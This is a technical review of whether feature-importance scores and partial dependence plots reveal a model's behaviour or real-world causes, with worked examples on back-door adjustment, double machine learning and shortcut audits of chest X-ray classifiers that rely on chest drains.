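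Researchers can build this error into their evaluations. They often score heat maps by comparing them with boxes that experts have drawn around the relevant part of the image. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can match the boxes perfectly and still be wrong about a model that relies on something outside them. They prefer a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, which tests an explanation method against what the model does rather than what an expert expects. Researchers insert known shortcut words into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the method ranks them near the top.

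The same error can also lead people to reject a faithful explanation. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study in which BERT helped choose protocols for brain scans. Removing the words that the heat maps highlighted made BERT perform substantially worse, but experts found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive concepts and emphasized generic or irrelevant terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the maps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. However, the removal test suggests that the maps were largely right about which words BERT relied on, and that BERT was relying on the wrong ones.

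### A plausible explanation does not make a model sound

Even a faithful and plausible explanation doesn't show that a classifier works well. Good service in restaurant reviews moved BERT's predictions in the right direction but by more than it moved the human ratings, and many explanations would show only the direction. A classifier can also use a sensible concept in most cases and a shortcut in a few that nobody chose to explain.

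Explanations may do little to help people notice a bad model. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions together with explanations. The wrong predictions alone could have caused the fall, but the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognize the bias. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

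### How recent papers separate the questions

Afroogh and colleagues sort the possible readings of an explanation into a matrix of four cells, according to whether the relationship is causal or correlational and whether the explanation is of the model or of the world. In only one cell does the reading succeed, because the tool correctly identifies what causes the model's output. In the others, the tool presents a correlation inside the model as a cause, someone mistakes a cause of the output for a cause in the world, or someone offers a correlation in the model as an explanation of the world. The last of these combines two of the errors above, since the score is neither a model effect nor a label effect.

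Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask instead what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They distinguish several answers:

- Functional: changing only this feature never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are.
- Statistical: the feature carries no information about the label, either by itself or once we know the other features.
- Risk-based: removing the feature doesn't raise the lowest error that the chosen type of model can reach.
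- Causal: setting the feature from outside doesn't change the distribution of the label.

Editing a feature has no effect on the model's output if the feature is functionally irrelevant, and no effect on the real-world label if it is causally irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues show with small examples that a feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another. If two features are exact copies and the model averages them, its output depends on both, but we could remove either without losing any information about the label.

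In another of their examples, the label is 1 when two coin flips differ. Knowing one flip doesn't help predict the label, but the two together determine it. Each flip is also causally irrelevant by the definition above, even though turning over just one coin always changes the label. This is because the label is 1 half of the time whichever way we set that coin.

They also warn that a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. Revealing a feature early can raise the output and revealing it late can lower it, and these effects can cancel in the average. The word "causal" can also refer to an effect on either the label or the model's output. Their general definition concerns the real outcome, but when they apply it to causal Shapley values, the outcome is the model's output.

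Shmueli and colleagues distinguish causal questions about outcomes from explanations of predictions, but one of their examples doesn't fit this distinction. For criminal justice, their causal question is whether the risk algorithm is biased against African-Americans, and their explanatory question is which changes to a defendant's age and race would lower the prediction. Both questions are about the algorithm's output, for a group in the first case and an individual in the second, and neither is about what makes people reoffend.

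Sarpong and Commey turn their warnings into a ten-item checklist for studies that report importance scores. The items include the model, the output, the method for filling in missing features and the results of faithfulness tests. The misreading of scores as causal effects appears only under the last item, known failure modes. Researchers could therefore complete the other nine items without stating whether their conclusion is about the model or the world.

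### Are explanations of models worth having?

These papers largely agree that a model's importance scores aren't enough to identify real-world causes, but they disagree about what to do with the scores. Sarpong and Commey would keep them and require researchers to report their assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues would choose the method to fit the question, and don't treat any kind of importance as the correct one.

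Afroogh and colleagues want to stop giving users after-the-fact explanations of opaque models and have qualified experts test and certify the models' outputs instead. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Developers would still have the explanation tools to help them find faults in a model.

They argue that companies sell explanations to doctors, banks and regulators as support for real decisions, so these users will naturally read the explanations as facts about the world. This argument is strong in medicine, because a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would help the patient and can't learn that from any score for the model's inputs.

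It is weaker for the rejected loan applicant, whom Shmueli and colleagues regard as the main beneficiary. Certification might show that the lender's classifier is accurate on average, but the applicant wants to know why it rejected this application. Suppose it did so because of the applicant's number of bank accounts. That is a fact about the model, and the applicant needs to know it to contest the decision, whether or not the number of bank accounts affects repayment.

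## When can a trained model reveal a concept's effect in the world?

Scientists often train a model to learn about the thing it predicts, not about the model. They might want to know whether air pollution lowers house prices, and have a model that predicts prices from pollution and a dozen other features. The model can help answer this question, but only if they also know something about what causes what.

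### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To plot pollution, we give every area in the data the same level of pollution, leave its other features as they are, and average the predicted prices. Repeating this for other levels gives a curve. If C is the plotted feature and Z is all the others, the height of the curve at C = c is E[f(c, Z)], averaged over the whole dataset. For a yes-or-no feature, the plot has only two points, and the difference between their heights is the model effect of editing that column.

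Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that statisticians use exactly the same formula, known as back-door adjustment, to estimate real effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(C=c)] = E[m(c, Z)]

Here m is the ideal predictor from the earlier decomposition, so if the model fits well and the formula is valid, the plot shows how the label itself would change under an intervention that sets C.

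The formula is valid when Z meets the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- C does not affect any of the features in Z, directly or indirectly.
- Z blocks every path in the causal graph that connects C to the label and starts with an arrow into C.

A path that starts with an arrow into C usually runs through a common cause, such as traffic, which may raise pollution and lower prices. If Z includes traffic, we compare areas with equal traffic, so traffic can't explain any remaining difference in price. But adding features to Z doesn't always help, because two unrelated causes of the same variable become associated once we hold that variable fixed, as positivity and humor did among the reviews the magazine printed.

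A good fit therefore removes the misfit, and the back-door criterion removes the broken link.

Zhao and Hastie tried this on data from 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution doesn't affect the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those features block all the back-door paths. In plots from three types of trained model, prices hardly changed until pollution was fairly high, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or an unrecorded common cause was responsible for the drop. In another dataset, the three types of model disagreed about whether slower acceleration makes a car more or less economical, so the back-door criterion alone wouldn't have settled the answer.

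### Features that break the criterion

A mediator is a variable through which the concept affects the label. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulate a world in which parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S:

- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0.5 to 1 increases funding by 1.75, which adds 1.75 to the salary. Raising P also lowers the salary directly by 0.75, so the total effect is +1. But if a model has learned the salary equation perfectly, its partial dependence plot will fall by 0.75, because the plot holds funding fixed. Someone who read the plot as the total effect of income would get the wrong sign.

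The same thing seems to happen in the Boston data. Houses further from the main employment centres cost more on average, but the model's curves show price falling with distance, at least very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that being near a centre lowers a house's price indirectly, for example through crime, although people will pay more to be near one if everything else is equal.

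We can recover the total effect by training the model without the mediators, provided the remaining features still block the back-door paths. Leaving out the mediators usually makes the predictions less accurate, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one for estimating an effect.

The criterion also fails when the model's inputs include a consequence of the label. Suppose a course raises the share of students who pass an exam from 50% to 80%, and everyone who passes gets a certificate. A model that receives both the course and the certificate can predict the result perfectly from the certificate alone, so its plot for the course will be flat although the course has a large effect. The parcel classifier shows the opposite error. The reading on the scale depends on the parcel's weight, so the plot for the crate slopes downwards although the crate's label effect is zero.

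If the plotted feature is itself a consequence of the label, no choice of other features will help, because the arrow from the label to the feature is a back-door path that nothing can block. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimates may be accurate, but giving a student a few extra points won't change how long she studied.

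Even a correctly estimated effect may depend on how people currently behave. Zhao and Hastie describe work by Caruana and colleagues in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. Asthma may really have lowered the death rate under that policy, but a hospital that sent these patients home because of the model's predictions would remove the treatment that had protected them.

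### One curve for two questions

Loftus and colleagues use the partial dependence plot to learn about the model instead of the world. They prove that the plot shows the effect of an edit intervention on the model's output, and they call this effect the feature's natural direct effect. The result holds even if the model fits badly or the data leave out common causes, because the model's output depends only on its inputs.

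A curve can therefore describe a model accurately but misrepresent the real-world effect. In the salary example, Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest whose curve for parental income correctly described the forest but rose where the true direct effect was negative. The curve also misrepresented how that direct effect fits into the total effect.

To find income's total effect on the model's output, users propagate the change in income to school funding with a causal model of the features, which doesn't have to include the label. If they aren't sure whether income affects funding, they can draw the curve under both assumptions and see how much it changes.

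Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, likewise separates "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". But he matches the standard definition of a natural direct effect to a different graph, the accumulated local effects plot. For a yes-or-no feature, this plot averages the change in output only over cases that don't have the feature. Suppose half of all people have a feature that raises the output by 0.3 for graduates and doesn't affect it for anyone else. Graduates make up 80% of the people with the feature and 20% of the people without it. The partial dependence plot shows a difference of 0.15, which is the correct average for everyone, and the accumulated local effects plot shows 0.06, which is the correct average for people without the feature.

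### Finding direct causes with a model

Cheng and colleagues try to manage with less causal knowledge. They use the average change in output when a yes-or-no feature goes from 0 to 1, which is again the difference between the two points of a partial dependence plot. They prove that this is non-zero for the label's direct causes and zero for every other feature, under four conditions:

- The data include all the relevant variables.
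- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- No feature is a consequence of the label.
- Every independence in the data comes from the causal graph, so effects never cancel out by chance.

The user needs to know that each feature comes before the label, but not how the features affect each other. However, the result covers only direct causes, so rain would score zero in an accident model that includes a perfect measure of road wetness.

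If a direct cause is missing from the data, a feature that it affects may also get a non-zero score. Cheng and colleagues count this as a success because the feature is a proxy for the missing cause. Counting it as a success makes sense for describing what a model has learned, but not for deciding what to change. For example, yellow fingers may be a proxy for smoking in a model of lung disease, but removing the stains won't prevent the disease.

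Cheng and colleagues tested their result on simulated data from random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. With no hidden variables, logistic regression models scored 98% to 99% in the sparsest graphs. With up to six hidden variables that had stand-ins among the features, scores fell to as low as 84%. With six hidden causes that had no stand-ins, scores fell to between 69% and 74%, and the models' accuracy also fell.

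However, these scores probably don't test the whole theorem. The formula in the paper could never give less than 100%, so it seems to contain a misprint. With the most likely correction, the score is the share of true direct causes that the method found. The theorem also claims that other features get zero, but this score wouldn't test that, because a model that responded slightly to every feature would still score 100%.

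A further test used a simulated insurance network, in which the damage to a car, its value and whether it was stolen directly determine the cost of a claim. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six highest-ranked features in the logistic regression all described damage or theft, but two of the top five in the random forest described how severe the accident was, which isn't a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who know the direct causes could use such rankings to choose between equally accurate models. That is a sensible check on a model, but a scientist who didn't already know the causes couldn't have learned them from the rankings, because they would have had no way to tell which ranking to believe.

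### What a summary of a model can support

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers often confuse auditing a model with learning about the world. An auditor may care how a model responds to an impossible input, but a scientist needs a summary of the model that corresponds to something real.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the world and asking whether an ideal predictor could answer it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how students' mathematics grades vary with their Portuguese grades, and has a neural network that predicts mathematics grades from these and many other features. She can average the network's predictions over students who have the same Portuguese grade. For an ideal predictor, this average equals the true average mathematics grade of those students, so it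 describes the students as well as the network. In Freiesleben and colleagues' data, the average rose clearly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20. Outside that range, the estimates were very uncertain, mostly because a network trained on different data might have made different predictions.

This summary measures an association. It doesn't show that teaching students more Portuguese would improve their mathematics, and Freiesleben and colleagues say that such methods only answer questions about associations. This is compatible with Zhao and Hastie's result, because their causal conclusion comes from the back-door criterion and not from the model. The researcher could also estimate the association without the network, by averaging the students' actual mathematics grades. A model is more useful when the question involves many features at once and few students share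 the same values for them.

### Using predictions as a component

To estimate a label effect, researchers now usually choose the concept first and use predictive models only to remove the influence of other variables. But a model can predict well and still bias the estimated effect. Flexible models usually shrink or smooth their estimates, which improves predictions but leaves small systematic errors. Suppose Y = C + 2Z + noise, so the true effect of C is 1, and C = Z + noise, where Z and the noise in C both have a variance of 1. If a model captures only 90% of Z's contribution, it subtracts 1.8Z from the label instead of 2Z. The remaining 0.2Z is correlated with C, so regressing the adjusted label on C gives an effect of 1.1.

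Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, reduces this bias by predicting both the label and the concept C from Z. We subtract each prediction from the actual value, then regress what is left of the label on what is left of C. If both predictions again capture only 90%, we subtract 2.7Z from the label and 0.9Z from C, and the estimate is 1.03 / 1.01, or about 1.02. The bias is much smaller because an error in predicting the label now matters only to the extent that the prediction of C is also wrong. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other cases, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result. The back-door criterion must still hold, because neither prediction can account for a common cause that is missing from Z.

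### FADO

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict each feature's effect on the label from a table alone, without a model of the label. They generated artificial training tables from random structural causal models and calculated the true effects for the network to learn. Given a new table, FADO estimates, for each feature, how much the label would change if that feature went from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

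They tested it on five small causal graphs that separate useful predictors from causes. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of the label. A linear regression's partial dependence plot is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, so the regression column shows the effect that plot would suggest.

| Causal graph | Feature | True effect | Association | Regression | FADO |
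|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → label | X | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| X ← Z → label | X | 0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| X → M → label | X | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| X → M → label | M | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| label → X | X | 0 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.00 |
| X → D ← label | D | 0 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 0.00 |

The regression estimates the total effect correctly when the back-door criterion holds, but not when the table includes a mediator or a consequence of the label. FADO correctly separates the causes from the other features but greatly underestimates the causes' effects. Flaxman and colleagues accept that it is better at ranking features than at measuring effects.

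On larger simulated systems with five features, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects when the relationships were nonlinear. This fell to 0.83 with hidden common causes. The correlations were between 0.48 and 0.64 for SHAP scores and between 0.49 and 0.57 for double machine learning. However, Flaxman and colleagues applied double machine learning to every column in turn, presumably adjusting for mediators and consequences of the label that a careful user would have left out. The test systems also came from the same families as FADO's training data, which gave FADO an advantage.

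FADO can't always learn the direction of an effect from a table. In linear systems with normally distributed noise, for example, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can produce identical data. If the effect of X on Y would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and both were equally common in training, the best FADO can do is return 0.5, which is wrong either way. In tests on systems of this type, its correlation with the true effects was 0.79.

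FADO did badly on data from a real experiment in which a shop randomly chose which customers would receive an email. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome, whether the customer visited the website. Changing this copy can't cause a visit, but FADO estimated its effect as 1.03. It estimated the email's effect as −0.01, missing the effect found in the experiment.

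FADO's apparently better performance on 124 other randomized trials doesn't show that it can distinguish an effect from an association, because the two are the same in a randomized trial. Its estimates for the treatments had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results, but those results were simple differences between the treated and untreated groups, which anyone could have calculated from the same tables.

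### Concepts in text and images

All these methods assume that the concept is a column in a table, but an image classifier's input consists of pixels. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that explanations should be about larger features that people can interpret, but that this brings back the problem of hidden common causes. Pixels fully determine a classifier's output, so nothing else can confound their effect on it. A concept such as "there is a dog" is only part of what the pixels show. If dogs usually appear on grass and nobody has recorded the grass, researchers may attribute the grass's effect on the output to the dog. Even a concept's effect on the classifier can therefore be confounded unless researchers edit the image.

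We usually can't read the concept off a part of the network instead. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit of an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, so changing that unit wouldn't be the same as changing any one of these concepts.

Text makes it harder to choose what to adjust for. We can delete a table column that records a consequence of the label, but a doctor may mention the symptoms, the diagnosis and the resulting treatment in one sentence of a hospital note. Adjusting for the whole text causes another problem, because the text includes the concept. To test this way whether mentioning wine affects a restaurant review's rating, we would have to compare reviews that have identical text but differ in whether they mention wine, which is impossible. In double machine learning, a model could predict the mention of wine perfectly from the text, which would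 leave no unpredicted variation in wine mentions to compare with the ratings.

Researchers can avoid this by extracting a few common causes from the text and adjusting only for those, but the extraction will contain errors. Suppose expensive restaurants always get good ratings and cheap ones never do. Half the reviews are of expensive restaurants, and 90% of these mention wine, compared with 10% of the reviews of cheap ones. Mentioning wine has no effect on the rating, but reviews that mention it are 80 percentage points more likely to have a good rating. If we adjust for the true price level, the estimated effect of mentioning wine falls to zero. If a language model infers the price level from the rest of the review and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to wine, the estimate falls only to about 67 points.

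## What can each effect show in an audit for shortcuts?

An audit for shortcuts looks for concepts that a classifier relies on but whose association with the label may fail where people will use the classifier. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time. The model effect can show that a classifier relies on a concept, but neither effect can show whether the concept's association with the label will hold.

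### What the two effects establish

If changing a concept changes the average output, the classifier responds to that concept, at least for the type of edit and the cases the auditor tested. But this doesn't show that the classifier is wrong to respond. In Toker and colleagues' disease task, for example, the fine-tuned models rightly responded to facial pain.

A zero label effect means that changing the concept doesn't change the outcome on average. This matters to a doctor choosing a treatment, but it doesn't show a fault in the classifier, since symptoms such as fever also have a zero label effect.

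### Two consequences of a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung may then appear as a thin line some distance from the ribs. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. The collapsed lung therefore causes both:

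line ← collapsed lung → drain

Drawing a line or a drain on an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has a collapsed lung, so both have a label effect of zero under an edit intervention. (Inserting a real drain helps the lung expand again, so its effect on the label of a later X-ray would be negative, if anything.) A classifier trained on ordinary hospital images may respond strongly to both. It should respond to the line, but relying on the drain is usually a fault.

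Suppose a hospital wants the classifier to alert doctors to patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Nobody has treated these patients, so they have no chest drain. The association between drains and disease can't help the classifier find them, and the missing drain may lower their scores. If a patient has a drain, a correct alert is useless because the doctors already know about the pneumothorax.

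The same reliance on drains might be harmless for another purpose. A researcher searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax doesn't mind whether the classifier recognizes them by the lung or by the drain, provided that drains are as informative in the archive as they were in the training data. The classifier and both effects are the same in the archive as in the hospital. The two uses differ in whether drains are still associated with pneumothorax in the cases the classifier receives, and in whether its output is still useful when a drain is present.

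Symptoms can fail this test too. Fever is weaker evidence of flu when another virus that causes fever is spreading, so a flu classifier that relies heavily on fever may need new training data.

### Evidence that classifiers use the drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet, a classifier for chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

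In that test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. A classifier that detected only drains would find 80% of them but miss all the untreated ones, which are the most dangerous.

However, a performance gap between groups isn't a model effect. Doctors are more likely to insert a drain when much of the lung has collapsed, and large collapses are easier to see, so even a classifier that ignored drains could do better on patients who have them. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* partly addresses this objection by grouping patients by the size of the pneumothorax. CheXNet performed poorly on patients without drains in every size group, and did notably better as the share of patients with drains increased.

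Another check is to compare patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax with patients who have neither. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a model's confidence in pneumothorax was higher for the first group. This comparison isn't an intervention either, and a recent lung collapse may leave other traces on the X-ray that could raise the model's confidence.

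In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) controlled the training data so that 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. The classifier's AUC was 0.995 when every test patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other test patient did. When the drains were reversed, the AUC fell to 0.226, so the classifier usually gave the higher score to the patient without pneumothorax.

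The test split had only 100 images. The researchers got the drain labels from another classifier, which they had trained on non-expert labels from *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), and kept only the images it labeled with the highest confidence. The drains in this experiment may therefore be easier to see than usual.

Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training makes a classifier match its scores to how common the disease is in each group, so patients with drains get higher scores. They corrected this by rescaling the scores as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In the earlier example of the marker and the genuine sign, a patient with the marker but no sign gets a score of 0.692, or odds of 2.25. The odds of disease among all patients with the marker are 9. Dividing 2.25 by 9 gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 0.2, which is exactly the patient's probability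 of disease when somebody sets the marker from outside.

After this correction, the pneumothorax classifier's AUC was 0.73 on both sets of patients. The correction didn't change how the network analysed the images, so the network must already have extracted useful information about the lungs. The method requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain.

*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a different remedy, marking the edge of the collapsed lung in the training images. On 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, the algorithm trained this way had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.778 for established algorithms trained only on public images without such marks. Tubes also distorted its results less. But the new algorithm also differed in architecture and training images, so the marks may not explain the whole improvement.

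### Combining the effects with stability

The table adds a column for whether the association will hold where people will use the classifier. The table assumes that the auditor has measured both effects with the same intervention.

| Model effect | Label effect | Will the association hold? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Not zero | Yes | The classifier is right to respond, but the response may be too large or too small, as with good service in restaurant reviews. |
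| Not zero | Not zero | No | The classifier needs new data, as with asthma in a hospital that stops sending these patients to intensive care. |
| Not zero | Zero | Yes | This is not a shortcut, as with a reliable symptom. The output may still be useless when the concept is present. |
| Not zero | Zero | No | This is a shortcut, as with the X-ray marker, or the drain when the hospital is looking for untreated patients. |
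| Zero | Not zero | Yes or no | The classifier gets the information elsewhere or misses it, as with rainfall and road wetness. |
| Zero | Zero | Yes or no | There is no sign of a shortcut, unless the average hides effects in individual cases. |

An auditor can't fill in the third column from either effect, and usually needs to know why the association exists. Drains accompany pneumothorax because doctors use them to treat it, so an auditor can ask whether patients will already have been treated when the classifier is used. Data from a second hospital can show that an association fails there, but can't guarantee that it will hold in a third.

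### Counterfactual invariance

An auditor who has decided that a concept shouldn't matter can apply a stricter standard than a zero average effect. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a concept if changing the concept never changes the output. Let X(z) be the input that would have existed if the concept had been z and everything else had been the same. The classifier f must then satisfy f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′ and essentially every case. This makes the model effect zero in every group of patients, so the zero average can't result from opposite effects cancelling out.

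This standard doesn't specify which concepts to choose. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst, who should not require a pneumothorax classifier to be invariant to the edge of the lung.

Ordinary data can't show whether a classifier is invariant, because each case appears with only one value of the concept. But invariance has consequences that we can check in ordinary data, and they depend on the causal direction:

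- In an anticausal task, the outputs of an invariant classifier are independent of the concept among cases with the same label.
- In a causal task where a hidden common cause links the concept and the label, its outputs are independent of the concept overall.

Diagnosis from the marker and the genuine sign is anticausal. The classifier that uses only the sign is invariant to the marker, although its average output is higher for patients with the marker. Among ill patients, its average is 0.68 with or without the marker, as invariance requires in an anticausal problem. For the classifier that uses both, the average among ill patients is 0.92 with the marker and 0.25 without it. An auditor who compared averages over all patients would wrongly reject the classifier that uses only the sign.

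Suppose we have a causal task, predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Half the reviews are about books. All the book reviews are upbeat, and none of the others are. Half the reviews of each type are detailed. Readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A classifier that uses only the amount of detail returns 1 for detailed reviews and 0.5 for the rest, so its average output is 0.75 for both upbeat and other reviews. But among the helpful reviews, its average is 0.75 for the upbeat ones and 1 for the others. Here the overall comparison is the right one, and comparing reviews with the same label would make an invariant classifier look biased.

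If the association comes from how the reviews were selected rather than from a common cause, the comparison within each label can also be right for a causal task. An auditor therefore needs to know how the data arose before choosing a test.

Passing the right test doesn't prove invariance, because the concept can affect individual scores without changing the overall pattern. A classifier can also fail the test without relying on the concept. If doctors insert drains mainly for large collapses, a classifier that ignores drains will still give higher scores to ill patients who have them. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard more information than necessary in such cases. One of Kina and Petersen's training methods has the same weakness. It compares patients who have the same diagnosis and penalizes differences in average score between those with and without drains.

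Veitch and colleagues used penalties of this kind to train BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about a made-up concept associated with the review's score. The task is anticausal, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the score. With the penalty for anticausal tasks, changing these words reversed as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with at least 2.8% with the other penalty. Strong versions of the other penalty also made the classifier less accurate. In another anticausal experiment, the other penalty made BERT more sensitive to the concept.

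### What invariance guarantees in a new setting

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, in an anticausal task, the most accurate invariant classifier remains the most accurate invariant classifier when the non-causal association between concept and label changes, as long as the causal relationships and the share of each label stay the same. Proving this for causal tasks requires further assumptions.

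They tested this by training BERT to predict whether readers found a review helpful, using data where positive reviews were mostly unhelpful. When the test data reversed this association strongly enough, ordinary BERT did worse than chance. Versions trained with the right penalty were somewhat less accurate on data with the original association but performed much better when the association changed.

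The guarantee covers only comparisons among invariant classifiers. Enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that must be invariant to enthusiasm can't use this extra detail, even though it would be informative in every setting. Invariance is the best policy against the worst possible change only under stricter conditions, including that the concept provides no useful information through such routes.

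Matton and colleagues try to make a classifier invariant to the shortcut after training. A second model edits the input to change the shortcut, and the method takes a weighted average of the classifier's outputs for the different versions. In the earlier example, an equally weighted average of the outputs with and without the marker is 0.64 for patients with the sign and 0.36 for those without. The marker no longer affects the output, but both values are closer to 0.5 than the correct probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

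Getting the correct probabilities requires giving the version with the marker a weight of 0.74 for patients with the sign and 0.26 for patients without it. These are the shares of each group that had the marker in the training data. Matton and colleagues show that the best weights generally depend on the training data, so an auditor with only the trained model and unlabelled cases can't recover them without further assumptions.

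### Switching the camera view on chest X-rays

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* measured a model effect directly. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion at ten levels of correlation between the disease and the camera view, then used an image generator to switch the view. Switching the view changed the predicted diagnosis in 11% of cases when there was no correlation and in 47% when the correlation was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. The researchers concluded that the biased classifiers relied on a shortcut.

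The rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence of a shortcut than either figure alone. Even the classifier trained without the correlation changed its prediction in 11% of cases, perhaps because the generator changed more than the view. In another test of the generator, a separate classifier identified the correct effusion status after only about 73% of view changes, although the remaining cases include that classifier's own mistakes.

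The audit did not measure a label effect. In another part of the study, the researchers assume that effusion influences the view, because very ill patients often can't stand and so have their X-ray taken lying down. Under that assumption, the view is a consequence of the disease, like the drain, and may carry real information about it. Calling the view a shortcut is reasonable here because the researchers created the extra correlation themselves. In a real hospital, an auditor would have to ask whether staff elsewhere choose the view the same way.

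Adding X-rays with switched views to the training data reduced the rate of changed predictions, from 59.3% to 11.5% at the strongest correlation.

### Erasing the disease from the image

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked for the opposite fault, a model's failure to respond to the disease itself. A model that answers questions about images can often be right without examining the image, because a question like "Is there a polyp?" suggests that there is one. Gurram kept the question fixed and erased the polyp or other abnormality. As a control, he instead erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

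Nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41% to 62% of the erased abnormalities. Gurram's main measure is the share of cases in which a model answers "absent" or refers the case to a doctor after the real erasure, minus the same share after the control. A model that responded perfectly would score 1, and one that always gave the same answer would score 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, while a small model that Gurram trained on such edits scored 0.76.

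But when two trainee physicians read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited, they still reported the abnormality in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The edit often failed to remove all the evidence, so a model that still reports the disease may be right. The colonoscopy results are clearer because the physicians' readings suggested that those erasures had worked. The nine models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for Gurram's model.

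Gurram also tested twelve variations in training or system design and 270 rules for turning a model's signals into decisions. Every apparent gain came from changing how readily the model output "absent" or referred a case, not from better distinguishing erased abnormalities from intact ones. An auditor who counted only false reports could mistake more frequent "absent" outputs and referrals for better use of the image.

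### Word patterns in a language classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava's audit of BERT and RoBERTa combined an association with a model effect. For each word pattern, they first selected sentence pairs that contained the pattern but lacked the label it usually accompanies. They removed the pattern and measured the model effect only if the classifier chose the usual label unusually often for these pairs. They used a second language model to reject edits that changed the logical relation between the sentences, so the remaining edits were meant to have no label effect.

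They then retrained each classifier's last layer on data in which the confirmed patterns were no longer associated with the labels. Accuracy on HANS, where word overlap is misleading, rose by up to 12.58 percentage points. The same retraining did not help on film reviews, where the edits had shown no reliance on the candidate words. This suggests that the measured model effects were a useful guide to which associations to remove.

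Human judgement can serve as a benchmark when nobody knows the true outcome. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) rewrites descriptions of patients in different styles while trying to preserve the medical content, then asks clinicians and language models about treatment, for example whether a patient can manage at home. Changing the style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. This suggests that the models rely too much on style, although the clinicians' choices may also be wrong for the patient.

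### Why an average effect near zero can mislead

Opposite effects on different patients can cancel out in the average, as when a marker raises the score for women and lowers it for men. Averaging the absolute changes would reveal these effects, but it would also include any random changes caused by the editing. Auditors therefore need a control, such as Gurram's patch elsewhere in the image, to know how much change to expect from editing alone.

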